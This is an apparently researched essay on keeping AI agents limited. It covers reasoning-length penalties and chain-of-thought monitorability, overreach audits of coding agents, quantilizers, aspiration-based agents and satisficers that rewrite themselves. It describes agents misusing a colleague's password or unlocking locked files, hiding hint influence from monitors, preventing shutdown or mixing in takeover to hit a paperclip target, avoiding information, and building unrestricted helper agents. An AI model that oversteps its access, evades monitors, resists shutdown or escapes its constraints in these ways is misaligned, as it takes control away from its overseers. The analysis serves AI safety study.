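Garcia hoped that less planning would produce plans that people could follow. People and automated monitors read a language model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, so it matters whether shorter reasoning is easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts brevity as part of readability, partly because long-winded reasoning makes it harder for weaker models to oversee stronger ones. But short reasoning can leave out what a monitor needs to detect misbehaviour.

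Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a case where a tighter limit made a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained a small model on maths with a maximum response length of 4,096, 6,144 or 8,192 tokens. They then tested, mostly by adding hints to questions, whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning what had influenced the answer. The monitor's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.36 for the shortest limit and 0.29 for the longest. On questions about code, the scores were 0.47 and 0.30.

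In a broader comparison, Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models under three kinds of pressure to be brief: a fixed cut-off, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same question. In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning became less useful for predicting how the model would answer similar questions. But in one of the other four, it became 65% shorter and slightly more useful.

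The losses came mainly from the models answering less consistently. One model originally predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the rest. After training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for the first group, in about half for patients with slightly raised glucose, and in a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor.

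Under the ticket model, we would expect some loss of consistency. An agent that searches thoroughly finds the same best plan every time, while one that stops early takes the first acceptable plan it happens to find. This randomness keeps the agent away from extreme plans but also makes it harder to predict.

Monitors could still usually spot improper influences. When models adjusted their advice to suit a user's views, the monitor's score never fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Results were worse for medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer. At the smallest length target, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Among answers that followed the hint, the monitor classified one model's reasoning as ignoring the hint 40% of the time, up from 6% before training.

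These losses depended more on how far training had compressed the reasoning than on its final length. They may also be partly reversible. When Anwar and colleagues trained their compressed model further to make its reasoning more informative about its answers, it recovered 56% of the lost readability on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

### Less overreach, or just less work?

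So far, the clearest effect of making a model think less is that it uses less computation to answer, and some of its answers are guesses. Weaker evidence suggests that it also games scores less, though the Claude results suggest that this benefit may disappear if the model doesn't think at all.

Gaming a score is also different from overreach. The model that made up a summary did less than its user wanted, while the assistant that logged a colleague's sale as its own exceeded its authority. A result averaged over both kinds of behaviour doesn't show whether low effort keeps an agent within its task.

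*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured overreach more directly. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions of people working with a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it while playing the user. In one scenario, the agent's login fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, a file the agent has to edit is read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the researchers check whether the agent changes anything.

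Across 900 of these continuations, three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least overreach) to 10 (most). All three had reasoning switched on, so the results don't show how less reasoning would affect overreach. Running the same scenarios at low and high reasoning effort would be an obvious next experiment.

I expect the effect of penalising planning to depend on the scenario. An agent can unlock a read-only file with one short command, but it takes more thought to work out why somebody locked it or to find a permitted alternative. A penalty on thinking could easily make that kind of overreach more common. It should work better against overreach that takes a long plan, such as quietly gaining access to one system after another, as long as the agent has to work out the plan itself.

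## Choosing among good-enough options: quantilizers and target values

A satisficer may have thousands of plans that meet its threshold and no rule for choosing among them. Two designs supply one. A quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take. An aspiration-based agent aims for an average result that meets a target without exceeding it, and favors safer ways of doing so.

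### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. A quantilizer needs a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives each option's probability under the trusted source. It ranks the options by expected utility and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by their base probabilities.

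Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee, and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 picks from the best quarter of their attempts, so it makes coffee every time, in a way that a person might have. With q = 1, it would imitate them, failures included. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over everything the people might have done.

Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The options that make the cut add up to q, and their new probabilities have to add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each by q. An option that straddles the cut gets somewhat less, and the rest get nothing. For every option, therefore,

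Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

The same limit applies to any group of options. If 1 in 10,000 base options is catastrophic and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a catastrophic one with probability at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. The risk reaches 1% only if all the catastrophic options are among the best-scoring hundredth.

The proof uses the utility function only to rank the options, so the limit holds however badly specified that function is. It also applies to harm of any size. According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's results, the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution at q = 0.1, and at most 100 times at q = 0.01.

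The satisficer that went through a million plans in random order behaved like a quantilizer with q = 0.001. Raising its target cut q to 0.00002, which made it much more dangerous. A quantilizer's designer fixes q in advance, so the agent can't lower it by becoming more demanding.

Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, describe an easy way to build something similar to a quantilizer with a language model that imitates people. The model writes N plans, another program scores them, and the agent carries out the best. A plan can win only if the model writes it at least once, so its probability of being chosen is at most N × D(a), where D(a) is the probability that the model writes it on a single try. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit but does slightly better on average. At N = 100, the winning plan beats about 99.0% of the base distribution on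 average, while a plan from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 beats 99.5%.

### How small to make q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the designer's true objective into a proxy the agent can see and a remainder that nobody wrote down. Suppose the remainder can only lower the true score, so the proxy never underrates an option, and that these unlisted harms lower the score of people's own behaviour by k on average. Then the quantilizer's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

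Here are some invented figures, with k = 0.5:

| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 25 | −25 |

A smaller q raises the proxy score but also multiplies the possible harm. Under these assumptions, no other way of choosing has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer.

The assumption about k seems reasonable when the trusted source is a competent person. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey reasons that teachers may forget to list some possible failures but can be expected to include mistakes they often make themselves.

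The other assumption is more fragile. Suppose half of people's actions have an unlisted benefit of 1,000 and half have an unlisted harm of 1,000. These average to zero, so people's behaviour looks fine, but the quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. Carey proves that if the proxy can underrate or overrate options by any amount, pure imitation is the only rule with any guarantee. If it can underrate them by any amount but overrate them only up to a fixed amount, either imitation or maximisation gives the best guarantee.

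Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a flawed proxy that a maximiser exploited. A car was supposed to drive to a finishing line but got points for being far to the right, so the maximiser kept it on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot got points for leaning forward, so the maximiser made it lean forward and fall over. A pinball player got the normal score, and the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

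The quantilizers learned from 901 recordings of people for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. They beat the maximisers on all three tasks, but beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and clearly only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks, even though pinball was the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the programs only approximated the ideal quantilizer, because they learned from a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly.

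In these results, quantilizers compare well with maximisers, but a designer still has little reason to prefer a quantilizer to an agent that just copies people. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which fits Carey's results.

### Many choices in a row

The limit of 1/q applies to one choice. An agent that works for a week makes thousands, and if it quantilizes each one separately, the factors can multiply.

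Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a person would take each one independently once in 1,000 times, completing the plan once in a billion times. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each step separately, it can take each one up to 10% of the time. It can then complete the plan up to once in 1,000 times, a million times as often as the person. In general, n independent choices can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times more likely. For ten choices at q = 0.01, that factor is 10²⁰, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

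The risk of harms that need only one bad choice grows more slowly. If each of 100 choices includes a catastrophic option that people pick once in 10,000 times, people cause a catastrophe about 1% of the time and the quantilizer at most 63%. That is a dreadful risk, but it is less than 100 times the human one. The multiplying factor matters for harms that build up from individually innocent steps. One commenter on the introductory post gives the example of daily stock trading, where correlations between days can multiply into something worse.

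The agent could instead draw complete plans from the base distribution and quantilize once, which keeps the factor at 1/q however many steps the plan has. But a complete plan must include a response to everything that might happen along the way, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions with an algorithm that isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary maximisation. The algorithm assumes that costs are independent, which may well be false for harms that build up step by step.

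### Safe sources and rare ideas

Every version of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one human plan in 1,000 involves fraud, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may commit fraud 10% of the time.

The designer also has to estimate the true rate of catastrophic plans. Being 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 examples without a catastrophe, and these would help only if they came from situations like the agent's. The behavior of office workers who have never been able to seize a supplier's factory, for instance, is little evidence of how often they would seize one if they could.

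A language model that stands in for people adds its own errors. One commenter says that such models are trained on a lot of fiction, which may distort their predictions of what people do. Another worries that a superintelligence could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous plan. The reply is that the superintelligence only ranks plans generated by the model that imitates people, so it can't add its own.

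Completely random actions would be a safer source in one sense, because a robot that sends random signals to its motors will mostly twitch on the floor. But a designer would need an extremely small q to get coffee from such a robot, and 1/q would then be too large to provide a meaningful limit.

A second objection is that quantilizers miss rare good plans. Suppose one researcher in a million would think of a certain cure. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer proposes it at most once in 10,000 times. To propose it half the time, it would need a q of 0.000002 or less. At that setting, the upper limit on the probability of a one-in-10,000 catastrophe is at least 50, which is no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. The quantilizer can't set a looser limit for brilliant plans than for terrible ones if people come up with both equally rarely. MIRI accepts that less extraordinary strategies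 bring fewer benefits as well as fewer risks. For tasks that good professionals already do well, this loss may be small.

A commenter suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth, to avoid the very top of the ranking, where a flawed proxy is likely to be most wrong. Sampling from any group of options with a tenth of the base probability can raise expected harm to at most 10 times its level under the base distribution, so the change lowers the proxy score somewhat without improving the worst case. It helps if the harmful options are concentrated in the top few per cent, but not if they are spread more evenly.

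### A few bits of choice

Another objection is that a quantilizer is much the same as a perfect maximiser that can output only a few bits. Draw plans at random from the base distribution and number them. A maximiser that may output only a number from 1 to 100 is choosing among the first hundred plans, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. On average, one of those plans is in the best 1%, so the maximiser does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. (There is a 37% chance that none of the hundred is that good. With 500 plans, or about 9 bits, the chance falls below 1%.)

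The argument can also be used against quantilizers. If every plan that takes n bits to describe has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, then the best such plan can't be much better than what the quantilizer picks with q = 2⁻ⁿ. Researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting what a superintelligence can output to keep it safe, and were not satisfied with that approach, so the objector concludes that quantilizers fail too.

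The first half of this argument is right, but it is a weak objection. A maximiser that picks from a hundred human plans can choose a catastrophic plan only if one of the hundred is catastrophic, so the best-of-100 limit applies. The second half assumes that plans with short descriptions are likely, which isn't true of a human base distribution. "Seize the supplier's factory" takes very few bits to describe, but hardly anybody who needs paperclips would do it. Using 6.6 bits to choose among ordinary plans is therefore much safer than using them to give unrestricted instructions.

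The objection gets stronger over a long task, though. Ten separate choices give the agent 66 bits, and 2⁶⁶ is roughly 10²⁰, the same factor as before.

### Quantilizers and effort penalties

An effort penalty makes low-effort options more likely, without limiting how much more likely. In the foundry example, a moderate energy penalty raised the probability of a false certificate from zero to one. If one foundry manager in 1,000 would issue such a certificate, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do it at most 1% of the time. But the quantilizer is not penalized for using energy, and would use as much as the managers do.

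A designer could try to keep an agent's behaviour humanlike by subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from its proxy score. Carey shows why this is weaker than quantilization. An agent that adds a score for resembling people to its proxy score, then takes the action with the highest total, may always choose something people almost never do. If the proxy is badly wrong about that action, there is no limit to the loss.

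The penalty on planning is a partial exception. In Kinniment's ticket model, the agent accepts any plan in the top fraction √(2c) of the distribution, where c is the penalty per plan. This makes it a quantilizer with q = √(2c), or 0.2 when c is 0.02, and the risk of an escape in that model stayed within the quantilizer limit. But a planner that learns to think of promising options first changes its base distribution, and nobody has checked how dangerous the new distribution is.

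### Hitting a target on average

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim for a target range instead of maximising a score. For example, a person might ask for global warming to stay between zero and two degrees without a fall in the world's GDP. The project calls such a target an aspiration. Simon's aspiration level was a minimum, which a maximiser would also satisfy, whereas an agent that overshoots a SatisfIA target has missed it.

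Suppose an agent has a target of 9 and two possible actions, worth 4 and 12. It takes the better-scoring action with probability

p = (9 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 5/8

and the other with probability 3/8. The average is 3/8 × 4 + 5/8 × 12 = 9, as required.

This rule can permit extreme actions if used carelessly. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. The agent could get the expected temperature exactly right by tossing a suitably weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The paper's algorithm allows the agent to mix less extreme actions instead, and to adjust its target as it goes along.

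In one example, a household robot is asked to get apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of arriving before closing time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Before choosing, the robot works out the lowest and highest average number of apples each action could lead to. If the target is 2.5 apples and an action can't deliver that on average, the robot uses the nearest average the action can deliver.

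| Action | Apples it can bring, on average | Target if the robot chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

One solution is for the robot to walk with probability 5/6 and stay at home otherwise. If it walks, its new target is three apples, so it buys three. On average, it buys 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

The other solution is to take the bus. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the robot keeps that relative position and aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. So at the market it buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If the bus is late, the robot gets none. The average is again 2.5 (2/3 × 3.75).

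Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that this always works if the target is within reach at the start and the robot's model of the world is correct. The proof works backwards from the last step. The robot mixes two actions in proportions chosen to keep the average on target. Keeping the target at the same relative position within the range after each result also preserves the average, because an action's range is the average of the ranges that its possible results leave open.

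The robot can miss its target if its model is wrong. For example, if the bus really arrived only a third of the time, the robot would bring home 1.25 apples on average instead of the 2.5 it was aiming for.

An average is also an odd goal for a task that happens only once. The household in the example shops every week and keeps a small stock, so good weeks make up for bad ones. Someone who wants one bridge would not accept a coin toss between no bridge and two, even though the average is one.

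### Several targets at once

Real tasks usually involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of quantities. The target becomes a region, such as "ten pieces of fruit, for at most one euro each".

An agent dealing with one quantity needs to know only the lowest and highest values it can reach, but with d quantities, the reachable combinations form a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues replace this shape with a simpler one that fits inside it. The corners of the simpler shape are the results of d + 1 *reference policies*, which are complete ways of behaving that the agent works out in advance.

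For two quantities, such as apples and euros spent, the simpler shape is a triangle. Suppose the three reference policies are staying at home (no apples, €0), going to the market (12 apples, €6) and going to an expensive shop (6 apples, €12). Their midpoint, 6 apples for €6, is the target. The agent uses the triangle to represent which outcomes are possible. It doesn't pick each policy a third of the time, which would reach the target on average but would be a poor way to shop. Each available action has its own triangle, and when the agent considers an action, it shifts its target into that triangle, shrinking the target if necessary. After it sees what happened, it moves the target to the corresponding place in the next triangle.

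This approach could also limit effort. A designer could make energy one of the quantities and ask for at most 5 MJ on average, though this would still allow a forged letter. The designer would not need a penalty rate λ that matches the scale of the agent's values, because the agent never adds the quantities together.

### Using the leftover freedom

Many combinations of actions usually hit the same target, so the agent faces the satisficer's tie-breaking problem again. In *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, also from 2024, Heitzig adds criteria for choosing which actions to mix and lets the target be a range.

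In Dima and colleagues' version, the agent first picks any one of the available actions. It then picks other actions to balance the first, and gives the first as much probability as the target allows. Suppose the target is 9 and the agent first picks the safest action, which is worth 8. If an action worth 12 balances it, the safe action gets a probability of 3/4, since 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 12 = 9. A wider target range can allow the safe action a higher probability. If any value from 8 to 10 were acceptable, the agent could take the safe action every time.

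Several criteria have been suggested for choosing among actions that meet the target on average. The agent could prefer actions that also keep the result close to the target in each case, or actions that resemble a default policy learned from people. The default policy would play a role similar to a quantilizer's base distribution, but without the quantilizer's limit on risk.

The most original criterion is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried, or if something inside it failed. The measure is information-theoretic entropy, which, when chance plays no part, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. An ordinary login that allows eight futures scores 3 bits, and an administrator's password that allows 1,024 scores 10 bits, so an agent that uses this criterion has a reason to leave the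 password alone.

However, the number of futures is a crude measure of danger. An agent that can choose among 1,024 typefaces also scores 10 bits, unless its model of the world leaves typefaces out. Giving that agent a button that starts a war would barely raise its score, because the button adds only one more possible action.

Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action with the best safety score, because that would again mean maximising a proxy, in this case a safety criterion. Their agent picks actions at random, with the probability of each falling exponentially as its risk score rises. With risk scores of 1 and 3 and a standard setting, it takes the safer action 88% of the time. Over ten such choices, it has a 72% chance of taking the riskier action at least once. A designer can lower that chance by strengthening the preference for safer actions, but this moves the agent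 back towards maximising the safety score.

They also consider random choice a safety measure in itself, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That seems true of most small actions, but it may not hold for an ambitious target if a fair share of the plans that reach it are harmful.

### What has been proved and tested

The proofs show that the agent meets a reachable target if its model is correct and the world has finitely many states and never revisits a state. They do not establish that the agent is safe. The time needed per decision grows only moderately with the number of quantities.

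Finding the reference policies is the least certain part. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes, so they ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, in random environments ten steps long. With d quantities, the average number of attempts stayed below 2d + 1, which is 17 for eight quantities. They also mention preliminary experiments in which agents with a single target seemed to learn successfully by trial and error. Their paper includes no experiment on whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

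A slightly corrected version of the paper appeared in February 2025. *Outlook*, a short post in the same series, sketches how an agent might break a big task into smaller ones, each with its own target. A related paper, *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (Shah et al., 2024), instead treats the aspiration as a minimum, as Simon did. It trains agents to surpass the standards that human demonstrators find acceptable, and these agents imitated good demonstrations better than existing methods did.

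### A few trillion paperclips

A reader of the project's posts objected that maximisation isn't the real problem. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still end up in a deadly conflict with people, because they would shut it down if they knew its goal. The surest way to get the paperclips might then be to remove the people first.

Three trillion paperclips of a gram each would take three million tonnes of steel, less than 0.2% of what the world makes in a year, so the conflict comes from trying to be sure of making them rather than from the material they need. An aspiration-based agent does better here than a capped maximiser because it only has to meet its target on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will shut the agent down before it makes any paperclips. It can aim for 3.33 trillion if they leave it alone, which gives an average of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3 trillion.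 It meets its target without making shutdown any less likely, just as the robot on the unreliable bus made up for late arrivals by aiming higher at the market.

This advantage is easy to lose. Someone who wants three trillion paperclips probably wants about that number every time, and would add a criterion that favours predictable results. Preventing a shutdown makes the result more predictable, so the agent would again have a reason to do it.

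The objection is strongest when no peaceful plan can reach the target. Suppose the target is an average of three trillion paperclips, but people would tolerate an average of only one trillion, while a takeover would produce nine trillion. The agent can meet its target by behaving peacefully with probability 3/4 and taking over with probability 1/4, since 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 9 = 3. The theorem guarantees that the agent will hit the target, so it will accept this risk of a takeover unless somebody has told it to refuse or to accept a lower average.

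The project team replies that a conflict like this is ultimately between people, because somebody gave the agent the task. The agent should reject tasks that are likely to interfere with what other people want, and for the most powerful systems, a group of people might have to approve each plan. The team says that targets may be a necessary part of a safe design, but doesn't claim that they would make an AI safe on their own. That is a fair answer, but it means that the protection in this case comes from whoever screens the tasks and plans.

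The same reader went too far in concluding from this that quantilizers are a dead end. How likely a quantilizer is to attack people in order to make three trillion paperclips depends on how common such plans are in its base distribution. If the base distribution comes from people who run factories, these plans are presumably very rare, and a single choice at q = 0.01 makes them at most a hundred times likelier. But if three trillion is far more than those people could produce, the quantilizer will fall short, because none of the plans in the best hundredth will reach the target.

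## Whether a limited agent stays limited

The limits described so far work only while the agent keeps the decision rule its designers gave it. A capable agent might change that rule by editing its own code, or build another agent that follows a different one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer can meet its target very easily by turning itself into a maximiser.

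His argument concerns the threshold satisficer. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. A maximiser of U achieves at least as much expected U as a satisficer in the same position.
2. A satisficer accepts any course of action that it expects to meet its threshold.
3. For an agent that can modify itself, becoming a maximiser may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its threshold. Armstrong argued that a maximiser in its place would do at least as well, so the satisficer would also accept becoming a maximiser, which may be easier than carrying out the plan. He concluded that unless designers very carefully ban every variant of this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

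Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because a maximiser can do whatever the satisficer would have done and does something else only when it expects to gain. Armstrong allows one exception, where others penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser. This exception could matter a good deal. For example, if a supplier sells wire only to satisficers and can tell them from maximisers, a satisficer that needs wire does better to remain one.

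The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for these premises. They show that the satisficer would *accept* becoming a maximiser, but it would equally accept staying as it is and carrying out its plan. Premise 3 gives it a reason to prefer the change only if it cares how easy its options are. A plain threshold satisficer doesn't, but a lazy one, which chooses the least laborious of its acceptable options, does. A designer who makes a satisficer lazy may therefore supply the motive that Armstrong's argument lacks.

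### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB found a case where a satisficer has to change to meet its target. Sally the Satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will take the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected number of paperclips is therefore

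½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So before the coin toss, Sally can meet her target by becoming a maximiser and cannot meet it by staying a satisficer. It doesn't help if she breaks ties at random and refuses the nine half the time, since that gives her only 8.75. She has to be certain to refuse.

But she could also average nine by making a smaller change, such as binding herself to refuse the first prize or raising her target to ten if she wins the toss. The game shows that a satisficer can have a reason to rewrite itself, but not that it must become a maximiser in everything it does.

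Another commenter pointed out that Sally needs no rewriting if she chooses a complete strategy at the start instead of judging each offer as it comes. She would pick "refuse the nine" and stick to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves as a maximiser. That is true in this game, where only the best strategy reaches the target. If the losing prize were nine paperclips instead of eight, both strategies would reach the target, and Sally could pick either. Armstrong added that a satisficer with limited foresight might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it failed to work out all the right strategies in advance.

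Sally would also have no need to change if her target were lowered to 8.5, because she would meet it as she is. An agent can be content with how it makes decisions and still do the ordinary work needed to meet a modest target. One participant missed this distinction when objecting that a satisficer content to remain a satisficer would never get anything done. The pressure to change arises when ordinary work, judged one step at a time, doesn't reach the target.

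Capping utility is another way to remove the gain. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, the winning prize is worth nine whether Sally takes nine or ten. The game is then worth 8.5 to her either way, so she gains nothing by changing. But the capped agent was a maximiser from the start, and it has the same reasons as before to make spares and inspect them.

### Adding an upper limit

In the 2011 discussion, a commenter proposed an agent that gets a utility of 1 when its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the range.

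In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong worked out a similar design, the "doubly bounded satisficer", which acts to keep the expected value of its utility function U between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. His companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, explains why a lower bound alone is not enough. If any option meets the lower bound, the maximiser's choice does too, because its expected utility is at least as high. Adding an upper bound means the maximiser's choice can be unacceptable even when other options are acceptable.

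The companion post has an example with three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. The agent has to keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. Somebody will remove one action at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. It can face three pairs, so it has eight possible policies. The table lists four of them.

| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
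| Always take the larger | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Always take the smaller | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Circular | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Circular, the other way | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The other four policies average 3.33 or 6.67, so only the two circular ones are acceptable. In the first of these, the agent takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No utility function could make a maximiser strictly prefer these choices, because its preferences can't run in a circle. (Choosing at random also averages 5, so the agent could do that instead.)

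The agent avoids becoming a maximiser of U, but it may still change into something else. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. The circular policies still average 5, but if the agent waits and has to choose between 0 and 4, neither action is acceptable because neither value is strictly between 4 and 6. The agent therefore has a reason to commit itself before it learns which pair it will face, as Sally did. When a reader asked about self-modification, Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and said it would usually turn into something else entirely, very fast.

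The agent can even turn into a maximiser of a different utility function. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* notes that if the agent knows exactly what every policy will produce, it could become a maximiser whose utility is 1 when U lands between the bounds and 0 otherwise. This is harmless in a predictable world, but in an uncertain one the new maximiser would have the same reason as the paperclip inspector to keep raising the probability that U lands between the bounds.

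The upper bound also applies only to the average result, so it doesn't rule out extreme plans. Suppose the range is 8 to 10 paperclips. An agent could seize a factory, then make 90 paperclips with probability 10% and otherwise none, for an average of 9. It could also build a maximiser, let it make a million paperclips, and melt down all but nine. Armstrong describes this failure as an extreme policy mixed with deliberate inefficiency, and concedes that in this respect the design is no real improvement on a satisficer. The same worry applies to SatisfIA's target ranges, which is one reason the project adds separate safety criteria.

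Limiting an agent to a range can also give it reason to avoid information. Suppose an agent has to keep its belief in some claim between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would settle whether the claim is true. Armstrong points out that the agent is better off not watching, since the video would push its belief out of the range. If its belief is at 0.3, it could have an unreliable witness watch the video and describe it vaguely, which might give it a 20% chance of ending up in the range. An agent that must keep an expected utility in a range can have similar reasons to avoid finding out how its work went.

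### Approving a rule and insisting on it

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would approve of building another agent that decides the same way it does. It is *reflectively stable* if it would approve *only* of successors that decide the same way. Arbital's *Reflective stability* suggests testing for the second property by asking whether, thinking as you do now, it seems unacceptable not to think that way.

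A paperclip maximiser will normally keep its goal when it chooses a successor, because one designed to make staples would make fewer paperclips. Arbital's *Other-izing* classes the satisficer as consistent but not stable. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 will approve a successor with the same threshold if it expects that successor to reach 0.95, but it will also approve a maximiser that it expects to reach 0.95.

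Armstrong goes further in a 2017 post, arguing that satisficers are inconsistent because they sometimes prefer to become maximisers. The game show explains the disagreement. Sally can approve another satisficer when she expects it to meet her target, as she usually does. On the game show she expects it to get 8.5, which is below her target, so she can't approve it. Arbital's claim therefore holds only when a satisficer is expected to meet the target.

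An agent can find satisficing acceptable and still not remain a satisficer. If it can rewrite itself, it may approve of becoming a maximiser, and a maximiser will hardly ever approve of changing back. Suppose a satisficer has a 1% chance of choosing to become a maximiser each time it rewrites itself. After 300 rewrites, there is a 95% chance that it has become one. The 1% is an invented figure for illustration, and an agent that never rewrites itself would avoid the problem.

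Arbital also describes a *meliorizer*, which keeps its current policy until it finds one with a higher expected utility. This rule is consistent but probably not stable either, because becoming a maximiser may have a higher expected utility. Arbital lists it as an open problem to find a rule that is stable, that an agent with limited computing power can follow, and that lets designers adjust how hard the agent optimises.

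### Whether quantilizers do better

According to Arbital, the quantilizer is some progress toward an agent that stays limited, because it is not indifferent between remaining a quantilizer and either rewriting itself as a maximiser or building a separate, more powerful optimiser.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a plan at most 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If one plan in a million in that distribution replaces the planner with a maximiser, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. A satisficer has no such limit. But a single such plan is enough to replace the quantilizer, and its risk of choosing one could still reach about 10% over a thousand separate choices.

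Arbital also gives a rationale for quantilizing that would make an agent want to keep doing it. In this scenario, an adversary can make some plans arbitrarily bad, as long as the average harm over the base distribution stays small. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely plans and the average harm can't exceed 1, the adversary has 1,000 units of harm to distribute and can put all of them on one plan.

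Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, and an adversary can subtract a total of 1,000 from their values. A maximiser always picks the best-looking plan, so if that plan is worth 50, the adversary can reduce its value to −950. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks evenly from the best 100 plans, so it loses at most 1,000/100 = 10 on average. If those plans are worth 40 on average, it still gets at least 30. An agent that judged its successors by their worst case would refuse to build the maximiser, however clever the agent became. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* claims more generally that an agent can have principled reasons to keep choosing at random no matter how intelligent it gets, and that reflectively stable quantilizers are therefore possible.

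Whether a quantilizer stays limited depends on plans that build dangerous optimisers being rare in the base distribution. In some jobs such plans aren't rare. An engineer who needs a delivery schedule will usually write a program that searches for the shortest route, which is a small optimiser. If 1% of engineers would solve a hard problem by building a very powerful optimiser, and their plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will build one every time. People also can't rewrite their own minds, so human behaviour contains almost no evidence about how a careful person would use that ability.

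### A lazy agent and its helper

An effort penalty faces a more direct version of the problem. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask the reader to imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hand over all the work. An AI that did its job and stopped, without any special dislike of work, might find building such a mind just as easy as doing the job. They add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind removing its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

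Suppose a task is worth 500 to an agent that loses 1 for each unit of effort. The agent would spend 100 units doing the task itself, or 10 units building a helper. The helper has no effort penalty and would then spend 10,000 units on the same task.

| Plan | Agent's effort | Total effort | Score if only the agent's effort counts | Score if all effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
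| Do the task | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Build the helper | 10 | 10,010 | 490 | −9,510 |

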